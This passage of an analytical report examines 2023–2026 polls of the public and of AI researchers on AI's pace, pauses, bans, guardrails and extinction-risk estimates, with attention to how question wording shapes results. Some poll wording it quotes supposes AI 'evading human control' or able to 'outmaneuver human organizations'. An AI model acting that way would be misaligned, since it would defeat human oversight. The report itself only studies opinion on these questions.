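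| As quickly as possible or limits, after questions on China? | As quickly as possible | 33% | America's New Majority Project, 2024 |
| Should the US cut red tape so its companies win? (Sacks) | Agree | 35% | Toscano and Stone |

The very low figures come from questions that compare AI's pace with the present. "Too slowly" got 2% in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 2% in Blue Rose Research's poll and 8% in AP-NORC's. AI was already advancing very fast in 2026, so a person who opposes every restriction could be perfectly happy with the pace and answer "about right". Adding the people who gave that answer raises the totals to 21% for Pew, 28% for Blue Rose Research and 35% for AP-NORC. Those are close to the figures in the lower half of the table. Most of the distance between 2% and a third is therefore the distance between wanting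 AI to go faster and not wanting it to go slower. (Not everyone who says "about right" opposes restrictions, so these totals are upper limits.)

Question format explains much of the remaining difference. The Fox poll makes respondents choose between speed and care, while they can agree with Sacks without giving anything up. AP-NORC's published results also include no "not sure" answer, which may partly explain why its 8% is higher than the other two "too slowly" figures.

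Asking whether people are optimistic about AI is a poor substitute for any of these questions. In Blue Rose Research's slides, 44% of people were optimistic about the future development of AI, but only 2% thought it was moving too slowly, so most optimists evidently see no need to speed it up.

The best estimate of the share of Americans who want AI to speed up is 2% to 8%. For the share who would choose speed over limits when nobody mentions China, the best figure is 19%, though it dates from 2024. The China questions suggest that the idea of competing with a rival can persuade between a fifth and a third to favor speed, and the upper end comes from people who had just heard that argument. About a third will agree with a well-written accelerationist passage when no opposing argument is presented. None of these figures measures how many people belong to e/acc or hope, as it does, that minds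 will spread beyond biology. If e/acc is no better known than effective altruism, about 1% of Americans could explain what it is, and fewer would support it.

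## Asking how fast AI should go and whether to pause or ban it

Whenever pollsters ask, far more Americans say AI is moving too fast than too slowly. Pollsters have a much harder time establishing what people want done about it. In polls from September 2025 to September 2026, the share who would halt more powerful AI, at least for a time, ranged from 21% to 64%, depending largely on which other answers the pollster offered.

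### Too fast, about right or too slow

The standard question is whether AI is moving too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. AP-NORC asked adults this in September 2026, and Ortutay and Sanders report the figures. YouGov (2026) asked 1,559 adult citizens in July for The Economist, Pew Research Center asked adults in February, and Fox News (2026) asked 1,005 registered voters in January.

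| Poll (2026) | Subject of the question | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September | Development of AI in the US | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |
| YouGov, July | Advance of AI | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% |
| Pew Research Center, February | Advance of AI | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Fox News, January | Use of AI in the US | About 60% | About a third | 6% | A few percent at most |

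(Fox News rounds its middle figure to 3 in 10. Bevan (2026), in *To AI or Not To AI?*, gives it as one in three.)

The "too fast" column hardly changes, even though the four pollsters recruited people in different ways and asked at different times over eight months. The other columns differ more, probably in large part because of undecided people. Pew offered "not sure" as an answer, and 16% chose it. YouGov's three figures leave out 11% of respondents, while AP-NORC's leave out almost nobody.

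Among people who gave one of the three answers, "too fast" got 75% in Pew's poll (63/84), 71% in YouGov's (63/89) and 65% in AP-NORC's. Leaving out the undecided therefore reveals a gap of up to ten points between polls that otherwise look identical. Both ways of counting are valid, but a reader should compare polls on the same basis.

The undecided may also explain most of the variation in the "too slow" column. "Too slow" got 2% in both polls with many undecided people, and 6% and 8% in the two with hardly any. If Pew had not offered "not sure", and the 16% who chose it had picked among the other three answers at random, each answer would have gained about 5 points. That would have raised "too slow" to 7%, close to what AP-NORC and Fox News found. Four polls are too few to prove this explanation, but the 8% probably includes some people with no opinion, and 2% is probably closer to the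 share of Americans who actively want AI to speed up.

Random answers can't be the whole explanation, because they would also have raised "too fast" to 68%, but AP-NORC found only 64%, even after months of alarming news. Perhaps undecided people tend to choose "about right" because it sounds safe.

Fox News asked about the use of AI, while the other three pollsters asked about its development or advance. A voter might be tired of chatbots in every product but have no view on whether companies should train larger models. The results are so similar that most respondents probably don't distinguish use from development, which is a reason not to read "too fast" as a considered opinion about the most advanced systems.

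"Too fast" also expresses a feeling without showing which policy the respondent wants. A teacher who can't keep up with chatbot-written homework and a reader of MIRI who expects extinction would give the same answer, though one may want a new rule for schools and the other a worldwide halt. Others may want nothing done because they doubt anyone would do it well. In the Fox News poll, 63% of voters lacked confidence that the federal government could regulate AI properly, so at least a fifth must have both had that doubt and thought AI was moving too fast.

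Democrats and Republicans appear to disagree more about the pace of AI than about whether to require safety measures. In AP-NORC's poll, Labow reports, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. But when the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked likely voters in June to choose between mandatory safety measures and no regulation, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose the safety measures. President Trump has opposed a slowdown, and 67% of adults disapprove of his handling of AI, so some Democrats may say "too fast" partly to criticize him.

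Older people are the most likely to think AI is moving too fast. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* reports 79% among those aged 65 and over, and Fox News found the same tendency. This fits the AIPI result that older voters are more concerned than excited about AI, but it gives little indication of whether they would support a ban.

### Slow down, pause or stop

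Quinnipiac University's September poll asked a question closer to policy, about what AI companies in the United States should do. Respondents heard four options and picked the one closest to their own thinking. Thirty percent chose stopping the development of powerful AI systems "until their safety can be evaluated," and 47% chose slowing down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion.

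77% wanted companies to stop or slow down, but in the same month only 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. If both figures are right, at least 13% of adults would slow or stop something that they don't consider too fast. These views can be consistent, since someone might think that AI in general is moving at a reasonable pace and still want companies to take more time over "powerful" systems. The answer options probably contributed to the gap too, because "slow down" sounds moderate next to "stop", and people who are unsure often choose an answer that sounds moderate. Elon Musk and the heads of two leading AI companies also called for a slowdown that month, so a respondent could choose it without feeling opposed to technology.

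CBS News similarly summarized its own September poll as showing that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. That summary also fits Quinnipiac's result, although three in ten did want a stop. It is unclear how drastic a stop they had in mind, because people could choose the same option whether they thought evaluating a system's safety would take a few weeks of testing or, as MIRI might argue, is impossible with current methods.

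Politico's September poll asked people to choose between pausing AI development to reduce the risks, because AI is already "good enough", and continuing because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. It had no option to slow down. The Express Tribune reports that 48% chose a pause and 31% chose to continue. Among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, 58% backed a pause, compared with 44% of Donald Trump's voters.

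The gap between Quinnipiac's 30% for a stop and Politico's 48% for a pause shows what can happen when a poll doesn't offer the middle option of slowing down. If we assume, for illustration, that both polls reached people with the same opinions and that everyone who wanted a stop would also choose a pause, the other 18 points of support for a pause could have come from the 47% who wanted to slow down. That would be a little under two fifths of that group. The rest would have had to choose continued development or give no answer. Politico's 21% without a choice is a large share, and some of those people may have wanted to slow down.

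The phrase "good enough" makes the result harder to interpret. People could favor a pause because today's AI already does what they need, even if they don't think AI is dangerous. Someone who finds current chatbots useless but fears what comes next would have to agree that AI is good enough in order to choose a pause. "Pause" is also milder than "stop" because it implies that development will resume. A pollster could test each effect by changing one phrase for a random half of the sample.

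The fullest survey on halting very advanced AI is Bryson Gillette's for the Future of Life Institute, conducted in September and October 2025. The survey described to respondents "Expert-level AI", which can do the work of skilled professionals without guidance, and "Superhuman AI", which far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks and corresponds to superintelligence. Both descriptions mentioned that AI's supporters expect great benefits and critics warn of serious risks. Describing the technology first was sensible, since many people would otherwise have had to guess what the terms meant. But the Superhuman AI description also said that such systems could "outmaneuver human organizations" and might arrive within weeks of Expert-level AI, which may have alarmed some people who had never considered the idea.

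| How should it develop? | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only once it is shown to be safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that only 5% chose "as quickly as possible" for either technology. Many more people would never allow Superhuman AI than would never allow expert-level AI, but the share happy with ordinary commercial development was nearly the same for both. The prospect of more powerful AI seems mainly to make cautious people more cautious. In total, 64% would either forbid Superhuman AI or make it wait for proof of safety, and nearly half of them would never allow it. The 64% includes both groups, although the Institute's summary can be read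 as if those who wanted a permanent ban were counted separately.

The survey also had people rate several approaches to advanced AI one at a time, so they could support more than one. "Slow, heavily regulated" development got 73% support, and an "immediate pause" until AI is proven safe got 64%. These add up to 137%, so at least 37% of respondents supported both. Supporting both is consistent if they wanted a pause now and slow development later, but some of them were probably approving of anything that sounded careful. Bryson Gillette also quizzed respondents on what AI can already do. Among the 15% who did worst, an immediate pause was the second most popular approach, but 39% supported unrestricted development.

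Among people who scored high on the quiz, 72% wanted Superhuman AI banned or delayed until it is safe, compared with 49% of low scorers. Bryson Gillette concludes that people who know more about AI are more likely to want strong rules. That may be true, but people who click without reading also do badly on quizzes and scatter their answers across all the options, so they would produce some of this gap even if knowledge had no effect on opinion.

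### How the rival option makes the majority

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) compared three approaches to AI regulation, two at a time (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Under "no regulation", AI companies would face no new rules, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models. Under the "ban", building anything more powerful than today's AI would be illegal "for the time being", until further research proves it safe. AIPI compared three approaches to local data centers in the same way.

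| Choice offered | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | Guardrails, 78% to 8% | 14% |
| Ban or no regulation | Ban, 63% to 17% | 19% |
| Guardrails or ban | Guardrails, 66% to 21% | 13% |
| Data centers with AI guardrails, or with no AI rules | With guardrails, 73% to 6% | 20% |
| No new data centers, or data centers with no AI rules | No new ones, 57% to 21% | 22% |
| Data centers with AI guardrails, or no new ones | With guardrails, 47% to 38% | 15% |

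The same survey thus found large majorities both for and against a ban. Both results are genuine, but they differ because a forced choice measures which of two options people prefer, and people may choose one only because they think the other is worse.

We can roughly estimate who makes up the 63% if we assume that nobody ranks guardrails last. People who want a ban would then prefer guardrails to no regulation, and people who want no regulation would prefer guardrails to a ban. Under this assumption, everyone who chose the ban over guardrails has the ban as their first choice. Excluding people who weren't sure, 24% (21/87) put the ban first. By the same reasoning, 9% (8/86) put no regulation first, and the other 67% prefer guardrails to both.

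When AIPI removed the guardrails option, 79% of those who chose a side backed the ban (63/80). Only 24 of those 79 points can come from people who wanted a ban all along, so the other 55 must come from people who would have preferred guardrails. About seven in ten supporters of the ban in that pairing chose it because their favorite option was missing.

The calculation assumes that the undecided would split like everyone else and that similar people answered all three questions. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) mentions using split-sample experiments for some topics, but its topline shows no separate sample sizes for these questions. If the same people saw all three, having just read about guardrails may have affected their views on a ban. The conclusion is still fairly safe, and AIPI also interprets the 63% more as a refusal to leave AI unregulated than as a call for prohibition.

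The 21% still doesn't show that people reject the case for a ban. The guardrails option describes rules that would keep people from making bioweapons with AI and keep AI itself from "evading human control". Anybody who believes the guardrails would work has little reason to want a ban. But whether they would work is the point in dispute, since MIRI's case for a halt rests on the claim that developers don't know how to keep a very capable system under control. A fairer question would say that companies must try to prevent these things and that experts disagree about whether they can. Support for guardrails would presumably fall, though nobody knows by how much.

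Among all parties, support for the ban depended on the alternative offered. Democrats preferred the ban to no regulation by 73% to 11%, and Republicans did by 56% to 24%. Only 26% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose it over guardrails.

The data-center results are odder. Support for keeping new data centers out of the community fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative included AI guardrails, with drops of 18 to 20 points among Democrats, Republicans and independents. But the guardrails apply to AI and its effects on workers, and hardly at all to the data centers themselves, so they wouldn't lower anyone's electricity bill. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 65% of adults in Quinnipiac's March poll opposed an AI data center in their community, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% citing water use.

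Some people may have cared about the job protections in the guardrails. Others may have objected mainly to the proposal for no AI rules and used the data center to reject it. Many respondents may also have skimmed two long paragraphs and picked the one that sounded more responsible. In that case, attaching the word "guardrails" to almost any project would raise support for it.

The pairing closest to the choice lawmakers face is the best guide to what the public would accept. The 63% would be the relevant figure if Congress had to choose between a temporary ban and no rules, but the 21% would be more relevant if a bill for mandatory standards were also an option.

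### Naming a cost

On an agree/disagree question in AIPI's poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI "smarter than humans" until they can show they can control it.

This is close in substance to AIPI's temporary ban, since both would forbid more capable AI until someone shows that it is safe. Yet in one survey, 82% agreed with the statement, 63% chose the ban over no regulation, and only 21% chose the ban over guardrails. The statement covers only AI "smarter than humans", which some respondents may consider a distant prospect, whereas the ban would apply to the next model. The statement also describes what companies should do, while the ban would make it illegal to do otherwise. But the question format probably matters at least as much as these differences in content, because a respondent can agree with the statement without giving anything up.

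Very few people would say a company should build a machine it can't control. Respondents can agree with the statement without accepting delays to new medicines, lower growth or a weaker position against China. The statement also leaves out who would judge the demonstration and what would happen if it never came. Respondents might well support the policy after considering all this, but the 82% result doesn't show that they would.

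Other questions named at least one drawback.

| Policy | Drawback in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI | None | 86% | 6% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it | None | 82% | 8% |
| Independent safety standards (Quinnipiac University) | Slower AI development | 86% | 9% |
| Bill requiring companies to run safety tests | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71% | 13% |
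| Formal safety review before release | Red tape, slower innovation, government control | 65% | 19% |
| Testing by government experts | Government influence, slower development | 59% | 23% |
| Safety standards shared with other countries | Foreign influence, slower progress while China continues | 55% | 26% |

All the questions except Quinnipiac's come from AIPI's June poll. The four AIPI questions that named drawbacks also gave the supporters' argument, so respondents heard both sides. Support was 11 to 31 points lower on these questions than on the two statements without drawbacks, and opposition was up to four times as high. Every policy still had a clear majority, which is better evidence of public support for oversight than the 86% for an off switch.

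Not all of the drop comes from naming drawbacks, because the policies also differ. AIPI found 71% support for a law requiring companies to test their models but only 59% for letting government experts do the testing, although the law is the more forceful measure. Some voters may distrust the government with the job. Pollsters could measure the effect of the drawback itself by keeping the policy the same and showing the critics' sentence to only a random half of respondents.

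Quinnipiac's question seems to break the pattern. Quinnipiac asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 86% were in favor. In the same poll, 91% said it was very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, in a question that included no drawback. The two questions differ in other ways too, but mentioning slower development can't have put off many people.

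The likely explanation is that most respondents don't see slower development as a drawback. In that poll, 77% wanted companies to slow down or stop. For them, "even if it slows down AI development" describes an added benefit. The standards had 86% support, so at least 9% of the sample supported them without saying they wanted a slowdown. Only these supporters may have seen a slowdown as a drawback. Their share would be higher than 9% if some of those who wanted a slowdown opposed the standards.

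Mentioning a drawback of a policy tests people's support for it only if they care about that drawback. Delayed cures would be a better test than slower AI development, because 83% of respondents in the Bryson Gillette survey called curing diseases a good reason to develop Expert-level AI, making it the most popular reason on the list. A pollster could ask a random half of the sample whether they would support a two-year pause even if it delayed new cancer treatments by a year, and ask the other half the same question without mentioning the delay in treatments. The experiment by America's New Majority Project suggests that many people also care about falling behind China.

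The wording would have to be fair to both sides, because the costs of a pause are uncertain. If pollsters state that a pause would delay cancer treatments by a year, they present the accelerationist forecast as fact. They do the same for the other side's forecast if they state that a pause would reduce the risk of extinction. They can instead phrase both claims as conditions ("if a pause delayed...") or attribute each to the people who make it, as AIPI did with supporters and critics.

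### Designs that make people choose

Pollsters could avoid the problem of the missing middle by offering a full range of policies in one question. They could ask whether the government should help companies develop AI more powerful than today's faster, leave the pace to companies, allow development with mandatory safety tests, pause it for a fixed period, or prohibit it until scientists agree that it is safe, with "not sure" as a further option. People who want strict rules but no halt would then have their own answer. Quinnipiac's question is a step toward offering such a range.

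Long lists of answers have their own bias, because respondents may take the middle of the list to be the normal opinion. A list with three kinds of ban and one kind of permission makes a ban look ordinary. The pollster can check for this by removing the most extreme answer, "prohibit," for half the sample. If support for a pause is lower in that half, some people were choosing a pause because it looked moderate next to "prohibit."

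A conjoint experiment varies several features of a policy at once. Respondents see two proposals side by side, each with randomly chosen features, and pick the one they prefer. Across many such choices, researchers calculate how often people picked proposals with a given feature. If a feature makes no difference, proposals that have it win half the time.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each proposal for regulating AI aimed at either innovation or safety, put either the government or technology companies in charge, and worked at either the national or international level. Respondents read about the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and then judged proposals for each area.

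Across all seven countries, proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than those aimed at innovation. Who should be in charge and at which level each made about a quarter as much difference. The preference for safety was similar whether the proposals covered workplaces, police or armies, and the United States was among the countries where it was strongest.

The 12-point gap means that safety proposals won about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. If the researchers picked each feature independently, half of the pairs had the same aim on both sides, so the aim couldn't affect the choice in those pairs. Safety would then have won about 62% of the pairs in which the two aims competed, because the average of 62% and 50% is 56%. That is a clear preference, but it looks much milder than the result Balara reports from a Fox News poll, in which 8 in 10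 voters chose careful over rapid development. One reason is that respondents in the experiment were also weighing two other features of each proposal.

The 62% figure also doesn't mean that 62% of people put safety first. If 24% of respondents always chose safety and everyone else ignored the aim, safety would win 62% of the time (24% plus half of the remaining 76%). The same result could come from nearly everybody leaning slightly toward safety. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities only by checking how consistently each person chooses.

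A tendency to say yes can't favor either proposal in these choices, because respondents have to turn one down each time. Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to rate each proposal separately on a scale from 1 to 7, and even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint. They take this as a sign of broad support for regulating AI. They may be right, but the tendency to say yes can inflate ratings of single proposals, as it can with agree/disagree statements, so the choices deserve more weight.

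International rules are a good example of the difference. AIPI found that 55% of American voters supported working with other countries on shared safety standards and 26% opposed it, but in the conjoint experiment, Americans showed no clear preference for international over national regulation. Many people may approve of international standards when asked about them alone, yet be just as content with American ones.

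The experiment can't show how many people want a pause, because none of the proposals included one. "Innovation" and "safety" are also attractive words, and choosing between them is easier than choosing between a particular medicine and a particular risk. A conjoint experiment on the pace of AI could instead vary what companies may build, how long new treatments would take to arrive, whether China accepts the same limits, and how likely experts think a catastrophe would be. A pollster could then compare how strongly each feature affects people's choices to estimate how many months of medical delay the public would accept for a pause, and whether that number changes if China doesn't join in.

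## Surveying experts and asking for probabilities

Pollsters who want to tell respondents how likely experts think a catastrophe is must choose from many estimates. One October 2023 survey of AI researchers produced averages of 5%, 9%, 10%, 14%, 16% and 19% for outcomes on the scale of human extinction. The figure varies with the question and the kind of average used. Newer surveys polled different experts, and several report nothing about extinction.

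### Who counts as an expert

The argument for AI extinction risk has several steps, and no profession has expertise in all of them. People who publish at machine-learning conferences know how developers train AI, but an image-recognition researcher has no special insight into whether a superintelligent system could overpower governments. Safety researchers have studied the arguments most closely, though many chose the field because the arguments had already persuaded them. Staff of AI companies see new systems first, but they also earn their living from them. Professional forecasters have a record of predicting events, mostly in geopolitics. Economists and other scholars of AI's effects know how societies absorbed earlier technologies, though that history may or may not be a guide to AI.

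To survey any of these groups, a pollster needs a sampling frame, which is a list of the people who could be sampled. A list of addresses works for the general public because nearly everyone has an address, but making a list of experts requires deciding who counts as one.

Expert surveys often recruit conference authors because their papers usually give their names and email addresses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the October 2023 survey of such authors, run by the research group AI Impacts. The team collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences and in one journal, and obtained 18,459 working email addresses. It offered participants $50 and described the subject only vaguely, so that people's views about AI risk wouldn't affect whether they answered. In all, 2,778 people (15%) responded.

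That response rate is normal for a large survey of experts and twice the cumulative response rate in AP-NORC's July poll of the public, but it still leaves room for a large bias. In the survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome from advanced AI. If researchers with that view were twice as likely as their colleagues to respond, the true share would be 23%. If they were half as likely, it would be 55%. Both are conceivable, because worried researchers may want to be heard, while enthusiasts may enjoy making predictions about AI. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of such a bias and found none that would change the results much, but there is little evidence of what people who didn't respond think.

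Surveys without a sampling frame are harder to interpret. For *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), Loakman and Lin recruited people in 2025 through university mailing lists, industry contacts, social media and SurveySwap, a survey website. They dropped self-described practitioners who rated their own knowledge of AI below 3 out of 5, leaving 76 practitioners and 212 members of the public, mostly in Europe. Of the practitioners, 31% favored letting companies train AI on copyrighted material without consent, compared with 4% of the public. A gap that wide probably reflects a real difference, although we can't tell which practitioners the 76 represent. Loakman and Lin note that practitioners may profit from such a rule.

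### Newer surveys of researchers, forecasters and staff

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large survey of AI researchers, with more than 4,000 respondents. The team at University College London (UCL) wanted to know whether the few voices that dominate public debate were representative of the field. The results were published in March 2026, but the survey took place in summer 2024, according to the team's first report, *Visions, values, voices* (2025).

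Karanam, a member of the team, summed up the result in the title of an article, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. Tech Brew (2025) reports figures that appear to come from the same survey. Misinformation was the most common concern, at 77%, followed by the use of personal data without consent (65%) and cybercrime (59%). Of the researchers, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, 33% thought the two were about equal, and 9% thought the risks were greater.

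These results are easier to reconcile with the 2023 survey than Karanam's title suggests. False information was also the top concern in 2023, when 86% of researchers thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fake news, which already exists. The UCL team's ranking of researchers' worries doesn't show how likely those researchers think extinction is.

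Other surveys compare experts with the public. In 2024 Pew Research Center questioned more than 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 people living in the United States who had published on AI. Pew asked about AI's effect on the country over the next 20 years, and Loakman and Lin report that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected it to be positive. An expert who sees a 90% chance of great benefits and a 10% chance of ruin might well answer "positive", so the 56% doesn't show that experts dismiss the danger.

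The Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Its panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, as well as members of the public and "superforecasters". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most superforecasters earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public expected AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

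The experts' figure is almost the same as Pew's, but the public's is 25 points higher, so the gap between experts and the public is about 16 points here, compared with 39 in Pew's survey. The answer options may have differed, and people who agree to make regular forecasts about AI may not be typical of the public.

The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median year was 2050. Half of 80% is 40%, so the typical expert apparently sees about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and a headline saying that experts expect it by then would be misleading. The report on this round gives no probability of extinction.

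Anthropic surveyed its staff and the public in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff and 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. The survey can't show whether the staff are better informed because they work with the newest models, or whether they joined the company because they already expected rapid progress.

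Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups therefore seem to disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about what effects those abilities would have. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports sample sizes of 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults, and median forecasts for American economic growth in 2030 of 17.1% for staff and 5.4% for the public. The researchers calculated the growth figures by putting the survey answers into Anthropic's economic model, so respondents did not state them directly.

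None of the study's key findings is about extinction. Two Anthropic employees publicly gave human extinction a 10% chance that September, but they were speaking for themselves.

Experts and the public can also agree on a forecast and still want different policies. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI conference authors and 825 American adults in May 2024 about whether AI will ever feel and perceive. Both groups gave a median of 2050 for the year by which the chance of such AI existing would reach 50%. Yet 66% of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, compared with 41% of the researchers. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites a study with the opposite pattern, in which voters and experts both favored regulating AI but voters thought risks to society as a whole were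 more likely than experts did.

### The 2023 extinction questions

The 2023 figures are still the ones people quote because no newer survey of comparable size appears to have asked AI researchers for a probability of extinction. AI Impacts had run similar surveys in 2016 and 2022. In an even earlier survey, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), experts gave about a one-in-three chance that very capable AI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Such outcomes can fall far short of extinction, so this figure is not an estimate of extinction risk.

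In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked nearly all their respondents about the overall effect of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assumed it would exist one day and divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

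| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the long-run effect is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance that human inability to control future advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

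The question about control has the highest figures, though logically they should be lower than those for the general question. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction; another, for example, is a war fought with weapons that AI helped to design. This pattern of answers resembles the conjunction fallacy that YouGov described in its poll of the public.

Chance is an unlikely explanation. The margin of error on the difference between two means depends on how widely the answers vary, which the standard deviation (*s*) measures:

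1.96 × √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

The means for the control question and the general question differ by 3.2 points, which is more than the margin of error of about 2.3 points (the standard deviations were 26 and 23 points). Adding "within the next 100 years" lowered the mean by 1.8 points, which is within the margin of 2.1. Either most researchers who expect a catastrophe expect it within that time, or they paid little attention to the time limit.

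The gap between the means of 9% and 16.2% is wider than either of these, and largely the same people answered both questions. The question behind the 9% assumed that highly capable machines will exist, which should have raised the answers, if anything. Part of the gap may exist because some researchers don't consider disempowerment extremely bad, but the answer format probably matters more. Dividing 100% among five outcomes reminds respondents of the ways things could go well, while filling in a single box for the chance of extinction does not.

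The two formats also give different impressions of the trend. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for the general extinction question went from 15.7% to 16.2%. A writer could report that researchers had become much less worried or that they hadn't changed their minds, depending on which question they cited.

### Whether researchers want AI to go faster

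Grace and colleagues also asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 38% chose faster progress (15.6% "much faster"), 27% the current speed and 35% slower progress (4.8% "much slower"). Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they had no reason to fear that a slowdown would let China get ahead.

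In the 2026 polls of the American public, only 2% to 8% said AI was moving too slowly. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers said what pace would make them optimistic, while the public judged the current pace. AI progress has also sped up, so a researcher who wanted it "somewhat faster" in 2023 may no longer want that. Still, differences in wording and timing alone probably don't explain a gap of at least 30 points.

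Some researchers saw a risk of extinction but still didn't want AI to slow down. In the survey, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and 65.3% wanted AI to progress at its current speed or faster. These add up to 123%, so if similar people answered both questions, at least 23% of researchers held both views. Some of them may have hoped that AI would cure diseases. Of all respondents, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had.

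A question that doesn't depend on the current speed of AI development would be easier to repeat. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes one from Field's survey, which asked when "we should build AGI". The options were never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. Until someone builds AGI, these answers would mean much the same in any year.

### Means, medians and round numbers

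Suppose nine researchers put the chance of extinction at 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 25% and 90%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the total, 144%, divided by nine, or 16%. Both figures are close to the actual results for the general extinction question.

If the most worried researcher lowers their answer from 90% to 45%, the mean drops to 11% and the median stays the same. If the researcher in the middle raises theirs from 5% to 10%, the median doubles and the mean hardly moves. A few extreme answers can therefore shift the mean a lot, while the median can jump when one answer near the middle changes slightly.

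That jump probably explains much of the difference between the medians of 5% and 10% in the 2023 survey. On the question about control, 51.4% of researchers gave a probability of 10% or more, so the median would have been below 10% if two in every hundred had said 5% instead. The means, 16.2% and 19.4%, therefore give a better idea of the effect of asking about control than the doubling of the median does.

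Writers can choose the statistic that suits their argument. *The AI Risk Spectrum* says that researchers estimate "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years", but omits the median of 5% and doesn't mention that the question also covered disempowerment. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes halting the race to superintelligence, cites the 38% of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. That figure is accurate, but the same result could be reported as 62% of researchers giving such an outcome less than a 10% chance.

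There is a respectable argument for using the mean. If a reader considers each of the nine researchers equally likely to be right, the reader's own probability should be the mean of their answers. The median would ignore how worried the person at 90% is. But this argument assumes that every answer is a considered judgment, and the highest answers, which often influence the mean most, may be the least considered.

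Answers of 50% are hard to interpret because people use the number to mean either an even chance or "I have no idea". Suppose one respondent in ten types 50% for want of a better answer, and the others average 12%. The mean will be almost 16%, and nearly a third of it will come from people with no opinion. The median will barely change. When Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked how likely it was that people could tell whether an AI has feelings, both groups averaged a little over 55%, which the researchers took as a sign that respondents were unsure. A separate "don't know" box would help, though some experts may be reluctant to tick it.

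Other round numbers cause less trouble but still limit precision. People tend to answer 1%, 5% or 10%, and hardly ever 7%. A median of 5% therefore probably shows little more than that the typical researcher finds extinction unlikely but worth mentioning.

Even trained researchers make mistakes with probabilities. In the 2023 survey, 196 of them gave AI a lower chance of reaching a milestone by a later date than by an earlier one. This is impossible, since anything that has happened by 2033 has also happened by 2043. When the team asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half as much money, data or effort, suspiciously many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%.

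### How the answer format changes the number

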